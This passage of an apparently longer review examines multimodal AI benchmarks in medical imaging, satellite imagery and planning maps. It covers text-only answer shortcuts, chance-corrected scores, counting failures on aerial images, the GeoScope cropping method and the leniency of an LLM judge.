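| Score without images | 60 + 25% of 40 = 70% | 20 + 25% of 80 = 40% |

The model scores slightly higher overall on X-rays, although it reads satellite images far better. If its accuracy on the image-dependent satellite questions were 70% instead of 65%, it would score 76% in both domains, and the overall scores would not show that its accuracy on image-dependent questions differed by 30 points.

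The no-image score makes it possible to recover the gap. If *a* is the normal accuracy, *n* the accuracy without images and *c* the chance level, then:

share answered from text: t = (n − c) / (1 − c)

accuracy on the rest: v = (a − t) / (1 − t)

For the X-rays, t = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 and v = (0.76 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.40, as assumed. The formula treats every question as either fully answerable from the text or not answerable from it at all, but in real questions a clue may rule out only two of the four options.

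### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the further questions that it gets right.
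4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

They applied it to three models and skipped the third step. The procedure removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
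| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Many of these questions would have been removed even if their text gave no clues to the answer. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be correct on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. With four options, this rises to 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. The removals therefore don't show that three quarters of the questions were flawed.

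Cleaning the benchmarks changed the rankings only modestly. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Those two models were then only one or two points apart on both benchmarks, about the standard deviation of each score. The swap is therefore less certain than the disappearance of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

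The gap between domains changed much more, growing from 10 points to 49. Before cleaning, the three models averaged 75% on MMMU-Pro and 65% on MicroVQA. Afterwards they averaged 69% and 20%. Text clues do seem to have hidden a weakness in a specialised domain, but the cleaning itself exaggerates the gap. When a model chooses the same answer with or without the image, the procedure removes the question if that answer is right and keeps it if it is wrong. The remaining questions therefore include many on which the text suggests a wrong answer, which could explain why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell below the 20% expected from guessing.

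The formula from the worked example avoids this selection. It gives an average accuracy of 64% on the image-dependent questions in MMMU-Pro and 52% on those in MicroVQA, a gap of 12 points. Both methods put microscopy further behind than the original scores did, but the size of the gap differs greatly between them. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

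### Altered options and swapped images

Another group of researchers changed quiz questions from the medical journals *JAMA* and *NEJM* in several ways to see what models from 2024 and 2025 relied on. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions, but from 81% to 68% on the *NEJM* questions. Clinicians who rated both sets had judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text.

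The researchers then selected *NEJM* questions for which the image was necessary. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Change to the answer options | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without images, GPT-5 scored well above chance on the original questions but exactly at chance after all the wrong options were replaced. It had evidently relied largely on clues in the original set of options. With images, the new options made the questions far easier, even though the images and correct answers stayed the same. Changing only the wrong options can therefore move a score by 25 points, which is more than many of the reported gaps between domains.

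GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the original questions without images because it often refused to answer. A very low no-image score can therefore result from appropriate refusals and doesn't necessarily mean that the text contains no clues.

Another test replaced the image with one that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which suggests that it often failed to follow the new evidence. However, the wording of the questions stayed the same, and a doctor might also hesitate when the text still described the original patient.

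The models explained some of their correct answers by describing features that were not in the image. When a model misread the image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake.

### Newer models and new exam questions

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now old, and there is some evidence that newer models make better use of images. On all three benchmarks in the first table, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and lower without them. On MicroVQA, it kept 25% of its above-chance accuracy without the images, compared with 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

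A benchmark that has been public for years may also have entered the training data. To avoid this, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. All four models were released before the exams. The best set-up got 94.8% right.

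The models did worse on questions that came with an image than on questions without images, especially when they didn't receive the image. Compared with questions without images, the odds of a correct answer were 0.33 times as high when the models received the image and 0.11 times as high when they didn't. At those ratios, a model that got 95% of the questions without images right would get about 86% of the image questions right if it received the images and about 68% if it didn't.

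In this illustration, the image adds 18 points, but the model still gets two thirds of the image questions right without it. The estimate is rough because García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón ran each set-up once and compared image questions with other questions, which may differ in difficulty. It also doesn't cover the models of late 2026. The result contrasts with *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, in which removing the images from the Spanish medical exam made no difference to open models. Those models may have read the images too poorly to benefit from them.

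### Satellite questions that need no satellite image

Remote sensing questions also often contain text clues to their answers. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Dang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of text-only models on XLRS-Bench, a set of questions about very large aerial and satellite images. Without the images, the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the reasoning questions, higher than GPT-4o's 45.2% with them.

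A comparison of GPT-4o with itself is more informative, since the two models may differ in how well they reason.

| Input to GPT-4o | Reasoning | Perception | Route planning | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 45.2% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| Without images | 52.6% | 26.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |

With the images, GPT-4o did worse on reasoning tasks, particularly route planning, but its accuracy at identifying land use, a perception task, more than doubled. A high "reasoning" score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can combine information from distant parts of an image. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 77% of questions about whether objects exist and how many there are without the images.

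Other remote-sensing benchmarks are less vulnerable. Dang and colleagues ran five models without images on the remote-sensing questions of *MME-RealWorld*. The best, Llama3-8B, scored 31.2% and GPT-4o scored 2.0%, while guessing would score 20%. Corrected for chance, the best score is only 14%, though Dang and colleagues conclude that text alone can answer a substantial part of the benchmark.

They then built their own benchmark, RSHR-Bench, and used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B to find questions that could be guessed from the text. Annotators rewrote any question on which these models did too well. In a question about the colour of a plane, for example, they replaced "plane" with "main object", because most planes are white. Qwen3-8B also tended to answer "top-right" when asked about orientation, so annotators sometimes changed the correct answer or chose a different object.

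On the finished multiple-choice perception questions, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0% without images, while GPT-5 scored 24.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.9% with them. All three scores are fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, whereas people got 130 of 135 sampled questions right. Unlike in the earlier cases, the text offers few clues, and the models given images do badly because they fail to extract the answer from the images. Similar scores with and without images can therefore have different causes, depending on whether both are high or both are low.

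### Context and prior odds

A radiologist usually knows the patient's age and symptoms and uses them to judge which diseases are likely. A medical model that ignored this information would be worse, so a high benchmark score without images may partly reflect sound medical reasoning.

A doctor combines the patient's history with the image. Suppose the history makes pneumonia four times as likely as heart failure, and the X-ray then shows a pattern that is ten times as common in heart failure. The odds of pneumonia to heart failure fall from 4:1 to 4:10, so the probability of pneumonia falls from 80% to 29%. A model that ignores the X-ray stays at 80% and diagnoses pneumonia in every patient with this history. It will be right 80% of the time but miss every case of heart failure.

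A model that answers correctly without the image may be relying on clinical information, such as a patient's fever, that would also be useful in a hospital, or on a pattern in the wrong answer options, which would not be available there. The no-image test does not distinguish between the two. Researchers could separate them by keeping the patient's history and replacing the options, or by asking for a free-text diagnosis, as in Radiology's Last Exam.

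A correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. The model may be able to reach the same answer from the text or from the image, just as a doctor might suspect appendicitis from the symptoms and then see it on the scan. Cases in which the image contradicts the text are a better test. GPT-5.4 often made errors on brain scans when the prompt named the wrong disease, which is direct evidence that text can override the image.

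## Counting and locating objects in satellite and aerial images

Counting ships in a harbour requires little specialist training. People got almost everything right on the satellite images of RSHR-Bench, where GPT-5 did no better than guessing, so a lack of expertise is a less likely cause of models' errors here than in medicine. The obvious possible causes are the objects' small size and large number. Researchers have tested both by changing how they present the image to the model.

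### What sets these images apart

Seen from above, a car is a small rectangle without visible wheels, and a ship can point in any direction. The scale also varies. *VLRS-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on image collections in which one pixel covers between 5 centimetres and 30 metres of ground. At 10 metres, a pixel covers about twelve times the area of a car, so the car disappears.

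Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 images for *XLRS-Bench*, with an average size of 8,500 × 8,500 pixels. Some objects in these images are only 5 to 10 pixels wide, and they shrink to one or two pixels when the image is scaled down for a model that accepts about 2,000 pixels a side.

Some satellites also record what people can't see, such as near-infrared light, in which healthy vegetation looks bright. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo. This works at night and through clouds, but the images are grainy, and metal looks bright in them while calm water looks black. General models learn mostly from ordinary colour photographs.

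VLEO-Bench, an early test of these difficulties, covers urban monitoring, disaster relief, land use and conservation. Using it, Zhang and Wang found in 2024 that GPT-4V recognised landmarks from the air and wrote good captions but had trouble counting and locating objects, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4V is long out of date, but newer models still show a similar split, although it is less simple than it looks.

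### Military sites, task by task

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 VLMs on 10,738 satellite images of military airports, ports, barracks, radar facilities, training grounds and launch sites. The multiple-choice questions have two to five options, usually four. For grounding, the model must give the coordinates of a box that sufficiently overlaps the correct one.

| Task | Best of 43 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
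|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of site | 81.7% | 61.0% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Whether an object is present | 86.8% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 56.3% |
| Counting | 63.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 56.3% |
| Relative position, such as left or above | 93.4% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| Compass direction between two objects | 77.0% | 74.8% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Compass orientation of a road or runway | 50.3% | 50.3% | 48.8% | 37.7% |
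| Grounding | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After correction for chance, GPT-5.4 does worse on the compass orientation of runways than on grounding, which Lai and colleagues call the hardest perception task. A model can easily guess one of four options but can hardly guess a box, so the grounding score of 49.9% needs little correction. The orientation score falls from 50.3% to 34%. If the counting questions also have four options, the counting score falls from 59.3% to 46%, slightly below grounding.

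The zeros for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL are suspicious, because Ma and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen3-VL on two other sets of aerial images and found that its boxes overlapped the correct ones by at least half in 53% and 58% of cases. RRS-10K requires coordinates relative to the size of the image, so a model that uses another scale would get no credit even for a box in the right place. This seems a more likely explanation than that the models found none of the targets. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the descriptions of the targets. A detection program then drew the boxes, and people corrected them.

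The scores for detecting objects are also hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.6 7B, an old model that got 20% on counting, scored highest at recognizing whether an object is present. Qwen3-VL 32B in its reasoning mode got 51.5% on that task but 99.4% on a related task with misleading questions about absent objects. It probably answers "no" too readily, which would explain the gap. GPT-5.4 was more balanced, with 86% on the first task and 89% on the second.

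In another task, models classify a site as civilian, military or dual-use. Phi-3 Vision, a small model, scored 96.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.3%. All the images come from military scenes, so a model could do very well by always answering "military". The task is therefore a poor measure of what models know about military installations.

The published results contain at least one error, since LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 and InternLM-XComposer2 7B have identical scores, to two decimals, on 18 of 19 tasks. The average over all 43 models is not very informative because it includes models built for reading documents, which scored close to zero on nearly everything. The results of the strongest models are more useful, and they show that these models are competent at judging relative position but mediocre at counting.

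### Subtasks on very large scenes

XLRS-Bench uses much larger images. The version most researchers run has 13 multiple-choice subtasks, and Ma and colleagues collected published scores for each. The table shows eight subtasks whose chance level can be inferred from the sample questions.

| Subtask | Chance level | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, chance-corrected | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects in the whole image | 25% | 30.0% | 7% | 21.7% |
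| Select every land use in the image | 7% | 17.0% | 11% | 26.0% |
| Direction from one object to another | 25% | 34.0% | 12% | 30.4% |
| Count objects in a circled area | 25% | 37.0% | 16% | 50.0% |
| Colour of the object in a given box | 25% | 41.4% | 22% | 43.1% |
| Category of the object in a given box | 25% | 43.0% | 24% | 46.6% |
| Whether an object is moving | 50% | 68.3% | 37% | 66.7% |
| Land use of a circled area | 25% | 70.5% | 61% | 81.5% |

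GPT-5.2's raw score is lowest for land use in the whole image, where it has to select all the correct options and no others. Four options allow 15 possible sets, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. After correcting for guessing, its weakest subtask is counting across the whole image. Its best by far is land use in a circled area, so general unfamiliarity with the view from above probably doesn't explain the low scores.

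Even the scores for counting objects in a circled area may overstate what models can do. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (*GeoScope*, 2026) calculated that a fixed rule, such as always picking the same position in the list of options, can score 37.5% on their 80 test questions from this subtask. GPT-5.2 did no better, scoring 37.0% on the full set of 100.

The options for whole-image counts are also very close together. In one sample question from Wang and colleagues, the model must choose between 46, 47, 48 and 49 boats. According to Deng and colleagues, neighbouring options differ by about 17% on average, so a count must be within about 8% of the truth to select the right one. A model whose count is off by 10% can therefore get the same score as one that detects almost nothing.

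*UHR-Micro* (2026) has 11,072 questions about tiny objects in images more than 4,000 pixels long, and gives partial credit for counts:

score = max(0, 1 − |answer − true number| / true number)

If an image shows 33 vehicles, an answer of 10 scores 30% and an answer of 30 scores 91%. The scores below therefore include partial credit and are not the percentage of correct answers. In the last two tasks, coloured rectangles mark the two objects.

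| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in the whole image | 37.1% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Count in a given region | 10.4% | 21.0% | 12.4% |
| Count under a condition, such as aircraft type | 26.1% | 31.9% | 15.2% |
| Direction between marked objects | 81.9% | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Distance between marked objects | 81.8% | 84.3% | 40.3% |

All three models are from 2026, and they still count badly. They are much better at judging the direction between two marked objects. GPT-5.5 counts less accurately in a given region than in the whole image, even though the region contains fewer objects. It may be counting in the wrong place, since it has to find the region from pixel coordinates or a description.

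### Too many objects or too few pixels

Deng and colleagues tested counting on square crops from aerial photographs in which every car, truck, ship and storage tank is labeled. They asked eight open models how many objects of one kind each crop contained. The crops were 256 to 4,096 pixels on a side and contained from one to more than 160 objects.

Qwen3-VL 8B's average error stayed within 15% for up to about five objects. Beyond that, the model increasingly undercounted, often giving round numbers, and above 160 objects its answers were on average 57% too low. Most of the other models also began to undercount at around six objects. Deng and colleagues use the term "counting horizon" for the range before undercounting begins. Neither asking the model to list each object before counting nor using a version trained to reason significantly improved the answers.

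A limit of five sounds like a problem with numbers, but the crops with more objects were also larger. Three further results suggest that the size of the view and of the objects matters a great deal:

- In crops of 256 pixels, which the software enlarged threefold, Qwen3-VL 8B stayed within 21% for up to 160 objects.
- In crops of 2,048 pixels at their original resolution, it undercounted at every number of objects, including one or two.
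- On drone photographs, where objects cover more pixels, the error stayed within 15% up to 40 objects. When Deng and colleagues shrank the same photographs threefold, the model undercounted throughout, by more than 20% beyond 20 objects.

The drone experiment is the best controlled of the three because only the level of detail changed. The crops differ in both the ground they cover and the apparent size of the objects, and Deng and colleagues found that size alone did not explain the better results on drone photographs. The number of objects still affects the results, but much less than one would expect from the figure of five.

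A simple formula describes the undercount:

average answer = a × nᵞ

Here n is the true number of objects. If the exponent γ were 1, the model would miss the same share of objects at any n, and a lower value means that this share grows with n. For Qwen3-VL 8B, a is 1.36 and γ is 0.76 with all crop sizes pooled. Among crops of the same size, γ is closer to 1, which also suggests that the larger views cause part of the problem.

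The formula also predicts how the total count changes when software splits an image and the model counts each part. For 40 objects, it predicts an average answer of about 22. If the image is split into four parts with ten objects each, the predicted answer is about 7.8 per part, or 31 in total. The total rises by nine because the same model is counting smaller groups. In the experiment, the actual increase closely matched the prediction for crops with 6 to 160 objects. Above 160, it was much larger than predicted because the smaller views also revealed objects that had been too small to see.

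Splitting an image can make a model count objects that aren't there. When a part contained none of the objects in question, Qwen3-VL 8B still reported about 1.6 on average. If all 40 objects are in one corner, splitting the image into four leaves the undercount unchanged, and the three empty parts add almost five nonexistent objects. A fixed 4 × 4 grid made this error worse, and when there were only one or two real objects, the model reported 2.6 times as many on average.

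### One question in GeoScope

Deng and colleagues used these measurements to design GeoScope, a program that works without further training of the model. It splits a view only if the model counts more than five objects, or if the model counts none in a view that the software had to shrink. In a crop with 33 small vehicles, Qwen3-VL 8B counted 10. After repeated splitting, its counts for the ten final views added up to 30.

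For questions about position, GeoScope calculates the answer from boxes. One question is where the grey basketball court in the central residential area lies relative to the largest rectangular soccer field in the same area. GeoScope handles it in five steps:

1. A small language model, which receives only the question, writes a program. The program names the two objects, the area that contains them and the relation to compute.
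2. Qwen3-VL 8B looks for the residential area in a shrunken version of the whole image. The area is still visible at this size, even if the court is not.
3. The software cuts that area out of the original image, and Qwen3-VL 8B draws a box around the court and another around the field.
4. The software compares the boxes and finds that the court is above the field.
5. It selects the option closest to that direction, "above", which is correct.

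Qwen3-VL 8B answered "below" when given the question and the whole image. In GeoScope, it only has to find the two objects, not judge the direction.

A small mistake in perception can still make the method fail. In a question about three buoys, the software divided the water into two halves, and the model counted one buoy in each. Neither count was above five, so the software did not split the halves further, and the total was 2. GeoScope then had to choose between options that included 1 and 3. It picks the most probable option under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with its own count as the average. With an average of 2, the probability of 1 is 27% and the probability of 3 is 18%, so it chose 1.

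A model can also reach the correct answer by accident. In another question, about red cars in a parking lot next to a basketball court, GeoScope counted the cars in a lot at the other end of the image and still selected the right number.

### What splitting and cropping improved

The table compares Qwen3-VL 8B with and without GeoScope on questions that Deng and colleagues had not used for development. They also removed or replaced parts of the program to find out where each gain came from.

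| Task | Model alone | With GeoScope | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLRS-Bench, count in a circled area | 47.5% | 63.8% | Enlarging the area |
| XLRS-Bench, direction | 33.5% | 44.0% | Finding the place first and computing the direction |
| *MME-RealWorld*, count | 25.2% | 36.6% | Cropping and always giving a number |
| UHR-Micro, count in the whole image | 23.7% | 40.5% | Splitting |
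| UHR-Micro, count in a given region | 13.1% | 49.3% | Cropping to the region |
| UHR-Micro, direction between marked objects | 65.6% | 100% | Computing the direction |

Cropping provides most of the improvement when a question concerns one part of a large image. On XLRS-Bench questions about circled areas, Qwen3-VL 8B did just as well when given only the enlarged crop and the original question. For a given region in UHR-Micro, counting in a single crop scored 42%, and splitting the crop added only seven points. Splitting helped most on whole images, where it accounted for 15.6 of the 16.8 points gained.

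Many questions in XLRS-Bench give the coordinates of a box and ask for the colour, category or movement of the object inside it. GeoScope adds a close-up with the box outlined. Accuracy over all 3,080 questions rose from about 46% to 72%, and the close-ups accounted for 22.8 of the 26.2 points. The gain isn't due to enlargement alone, because the outline also means the model doesn't have to locate the coordinates. A close-up adds no knowledge of remote sensing, so the model must already have had enough to answer these questions.

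On UHR-Micro, Qwen3-VL 8B also got a third of the directions wrong, even with a coloured rectangle around each object. Calculating the direction from the same rectangles always gave the right answer. Neither tiny objects nor missing knowledge explains the model's errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% without help, so this weakness has mostly disappeared in at least one newer model. On the direction questions of XLRS-Bench, where the objects are not marked, GeoScope's main remaining error seems to be locating the wrong object, since the direction it computed was more than 45 degrees off in 86% of its wrong answers.

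The gain on *MME-RealWorld* is much less impressive than it looks. The option that says the image does not show the number is correct for only 5 of the benchmark's 1,226 counting questions, but Qwen3-VL 8B chose it 35% of the time. When Deng and colleagues barred the model from choosing it, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 35.5%, almost the same as GeoScope's 36.6%. Always picking option B would have scored 31.5%. Much of the apparent counting problem on this benchmark therefore comes from models declining to give a number, which also fits GPT-4o mini's below-chance score on the same images.

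When the correct number was the largest answer offered, GeoScope scored 58% and its base model 5%. On the other questions, GeoScope scored slightly lower than the base model and well below the version barred from the useless option. Most of those questions involve five objects or fewer, where splitting can do more harm than good.

Counts for entire scenes in XLRS-Bench remained poor. GeoScope raised the score from 10% to 35%, but always choosing the second-largest number would have scored 37.5%. Splitting stopped the counts from being too low on average, but they were still typically much too far from the true number to distinguish between the closely spaced options.

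### Aircraft types, coarse pixels and radar

Enlarging the image helped much less when the question needed finer recognition. Half of the conditional counting questions in UHR-Micro specify an aircraft type, such as the Airbus A220. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 3% on these, and GeoScope raised that only to 8%. Distinguishing an A220 from similar airliners in an overhead image takes knowledge most people lack, so the first candidate explanation is plausible. The images may also contain too little detail. Testing aircraft experts on them could settle this.

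Ma and colleagues report results on EuroSAT, a set of coarse satellite images, at ten metres per pixel, in which a model must name the type of land cover. InternVL3.5, a general open model, got 53% right, compared with 92% on a set of sharp aerial images. The two sets have different categories, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the prompt included one solved example. The example did not make the test images sharper, but it may have shown the model what a category looks like from space, or only what the dataset's labels mean.

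There is little evidence on how well the models interpret radar and infrared images. RRS-10K contains only optical images. Luo and colleagues used elevation maps and near-infrared images to write questions for VLRS-Bench, but gave the models only ordinary colour images. Ma and colleagues showed several models radar and false-colour images and found most of the answers unsatisfactory. However, they present these as individual examples, and the models also had trouble handling several images at once.

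LHRS-Bench, a set of 690 questions about images from Google Earth, has a category for recognising the type of sensor. GPT-4o scored 65% in this category and Qwen3-VL 26%, although Qwen3-VL was better at identifying objects and counting. Nearly all the scores in the category, including these two, are multiples of 1/23, so the category probably contains only 23 questions. Naming a sensor is also a different task from counting ships in its images. Unfamiliar sensors could well make counting harder, but they can't explain the low scores above, which come from ordinary colour images.

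### Specialist and generalist models

Developers have trained many VLMs on satellite and aerial images. In 2026, Ma and colleagues compared these specialized models with general ones, running some tests themselves and collecting other scores from published work. The specialized models scored clearly higher on some tasks and lower on others.

| Benchmark and task | Best specialist | Best generalist |
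|---|---|---|
| VRSBench, grounding | RSThinker, 90.4% | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 63.8% |
| DIOR-RSVG, grounding | RSThinker, 93.1% | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 59.6% |
| RSVQA-HR, presence and comparison | Falcon, 81.2% | InternVL3.5, 73.3% |
| XLRS-Bench, average of 13 subtasks | ScaleEarth, 57.4% | Qwen3-VL 235B, 51.1% |
| LHRS-Bench, mixed questions | ZoomEarth, 64.1% | GPT-4o, 67.8% |
| FIT-RSRC, relations between objects | SkySenseGPT, 55.5% | Qwen3-VL, 64.3% |

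Specialist models show their largest benefit in grounding, though not all of them benefit. Geo-R1 and ZoomEarth scored 26% and 23% on VRSBench, less than half of Qwen3-VL's 53%. RSThinker's scores come from its own developers. Some specialists were also trained on images or labels from the datasets in the test, which Ma and colleagues list as a risk for most of these benchmarks. The risk also applies, though less directly, when a benchmark reuses public images with new questions. Luo and colleagues count six public datasets used in XLRS-Bench and eight in GEOBench-VLM, another benchmark with a mix of remote-sensing tasks.

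Narrow training can make a model worse at following instructions. Falcon had the best score on RSVQA-HR but got only 8.2% on FIT-RSRC, where most questions have four options and guessing would score around 25%. Poor image understanding alone wouldn't put it so far below chance, so it presumably failed to answer in the required form. When Ma and colleagues asked GeoLLaVA-8K for a box around a swimming pool, it replied "A", as if the question were multiple choice. The same model did well on the multiple-choice questions in XLRS-Bench, which its training had prepared it for.

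ScaleEarth offers a closer comparison because it adapts Qwen3-VL 8B to images with different amounts of ground per pixel. On XLRS-Bench, the score for whole-image counts rose from 21.7% to 41.7%, for directions from 30.4% to 39.7%, and for route planning from 37.0% to 57.3%. For circled areas, the counting score rose by only two points and the land-use score fell by three. The gain in route planning is doubtful evidence of better vision, since GPT-4o did better on that task without the images than with them.

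GeoScope, which uses the same Qwen3-VL 8B without additional training, averages 60.0% over the 13 subtasks. Better cropping can therefore match much of the gain from specialist training on this benchmark. The two could also complement each other, because GeoScope leaves questions about land use and route planning to the underlying model.

VLRS-Bench has 2,000 questions on why a landscape looks as it does, what to build or do there, and how it will change. The best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 45.8%, and the best specialist model scored 36.0%. Luo and colleagues report an average of 33.7% for four specialist models and 31.4% for 19 general ones, and conclude that specialists often beat larger generalists. However, the average for general models is low because it includes many small and old ones.

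The averages also cover different tasks. Two of the four specialists, GeoChat and VHM, could not do the eight tasks that require several images, which were harder for the generalists. On the six single-image tasks, the two groups were nearly equal, at 34.2% and 33.9%. On the other eight, the two remaining specialists averaged 33.3% and the generalists 29.2%. Specialist training may help with changes over time, but the evidence comes from only two models. The scores also depend heavily on the question format. On true-or-false questions, the average was 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

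Reported scores sometimes differ even for the same model on the same benchmark. Text-Before-Vision, a model trained to zoom in on satellite images, averaged 60.4% on XLRS-Bench in its developers' tests, which sampled 32 answers per question and used their own scoring program. Deng and colleagues got 50.5% when they ran the published model with one answer per question. This difference of about ten points from the test procedure is larger than the best specialist's lead over the best generalist in the table above.

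Specialist training has improved counting less than the headline scores suggest. RS-OPSD, another model trained from Qwen3-VL 8B, scores 37.4% on the counting questions in *MME-RealWorld*, compared with 25.5% for the original model. But the original model scores 35.6% once it can no longer answer that the number is not shown, less than two points below RS-OPSD.

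## Reading planning maps and measuring cities

The "urban planning" category in *HRScene* contains street scenes and crowds but no planning maps, so models' low score on it is poor evidence of how well they would do a planner's work. Some newer benchmarks use tasks closer to that work, such as interpreting official planning maps or estimating the share of land under buildings. Others ask models to match a street photograph with an overhead view of the same place.

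### What a planning map encodes

A statutory planning map is part of a plan with legal force. It shows where housing, industry and farmland may go, which roads and railways the authorities intend to build, and where development must stop. The map uses colours, line styles and symbols, which the legend explains. A reader can't tell from the shape of a pale green patch whether it is a park, a farm or a nature reserve.

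*PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types of plan in China. A master plan shows the broad structure of a province or city. A regulatory detailed plan sets limits for individual plots, including building height and floor area ratio, which is the permitted floor space divided by the area of the plot. With a ratio of 2, a 1,000-square-metre plot can have 2,000 square metres of floor space, for example in four storeys that each cover half the plot. A site plan shows the layout of the buildings.

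PlanBench-V, which came out in June 2026, divides the reading of such maps into four levels. One of its sample questions is about Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast, and asks where the "ecological protection redlines" mainly lie. These redlines mark areas in which China restricts development to protect nature. A planner working with this map would go through all four levels:

1. **Perception:** find the redline symbol in the legend and the matching areas on the map.
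2. **Reasoning:** work out in which parts of the province these areas are concentrated, which is the sample question.
3. **Association:** name the policies and regulations that apply there.
4. **Implementation:** judge a proposal, such as which of two directions a city should grow in, and justify the choice.

An error at the first level can cause errors at the others. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models confused green buffer zones with protected farmland. A model that does this will cite the wrong rules even if it can state the rules for both kinds of land correctly.

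### How the judge awards points

The benchmark has 223 maps and 1,629 questions. About 69% of the questions are about Chinese master plans or material from China's qualifying exam for planners, and the rest are about maps from eight other countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on a subset of 300 questions, starting with 11 models in 2025 and adding six more in 2026. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 0 to 2.

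The same team had already used these questions to test a specialist model in *PlanGPT-VL* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which includes the judge's instructions. Each question has a list of scoring points, and an answer earns one point for each that it covers correctly. The score is the share of points earned, which Chen and colleagues apparently doubled.

One of the printed examples shows how generous this scoring can be. The question is how Jiangsu promotes the integration of town and country. According to the reference answer, the plan limits the expansion of urban areas to 1.3 times their 2020 size. The model wrote about "comprehensive planning" and never mentioned this limit, but the judge still awarded the point. The whole answer was made up of general remarks about infrastructure, land use and rural services that would fit almost any province, yet it got five points out of six, or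 1.67 on the scale of 2.

### Gains between 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o scored highest in the first round (1.342), and Qwen3.6-Plus scored highest in the second (1.701). The table shows the average for each task in each round, sorted by the 2026 average.

| Task | Level | Questions in the full set | 2025 average | 2026 average | Gain | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise map elements | Perception | 317 | 0.975 | 1.402 | 0.427 | 1.751 |
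| Spatial relationships | Reasoning | 300 | 0.883 | 1.426 | 0.543 | 1.670 |
| Evaluate a scheme | Implementation | 20 | 0.803 | 1.427 | 0.624 | 1.619 |
| Link to policy | Association | 294 | 1.102 | 1.456 | 0.354 | 1.619 |
| Make a decision | Implementation | 9 | 0.969 | 1.470 | 0.501 | 1.710 |
| Classify the plan | Reasoning | 294 | 1.134 | 1.475 | 0.341 | 1.672 |
| Planning-specific reasoning | Reasoning | 294 | 1.053 | 1.511 | 0.458 | 1.744 |
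| Describe the map | Perception | 101 | 1.518 | 1.767 | 0.249 | 1.950 |

Chen and colleagues report a 27% improvement from the best model of 2025 to the best of 2026 and credit better reasoning. But they measure from GPT-4o and leave out Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a general model that scored higher, at 1.616, in Zhu and colleagues' earlier tests. The scores should be comparable, because the two papers give identical totals for the 11 models they share. Measured from 1.616, the improvement is 5%, and Qwen3.6-Plus is the only model in the second round that beats Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

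The averages also cover different kinds of models. Most in the first round were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, while the second round consisted mainly of flagship models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

### Three planning students

To provide a human reference, three graduate students of urban planning answered 40 questions, five from each task. GPT-4o mini gave their answers an average score of 1.377. Three stricter judges gave the same answers averages of 1.342 (GPT-4o), 1.289 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 1.255 (GPT-5.4). The judges ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations above 0.75 for every pair, but scores from different judges aren't comparable.

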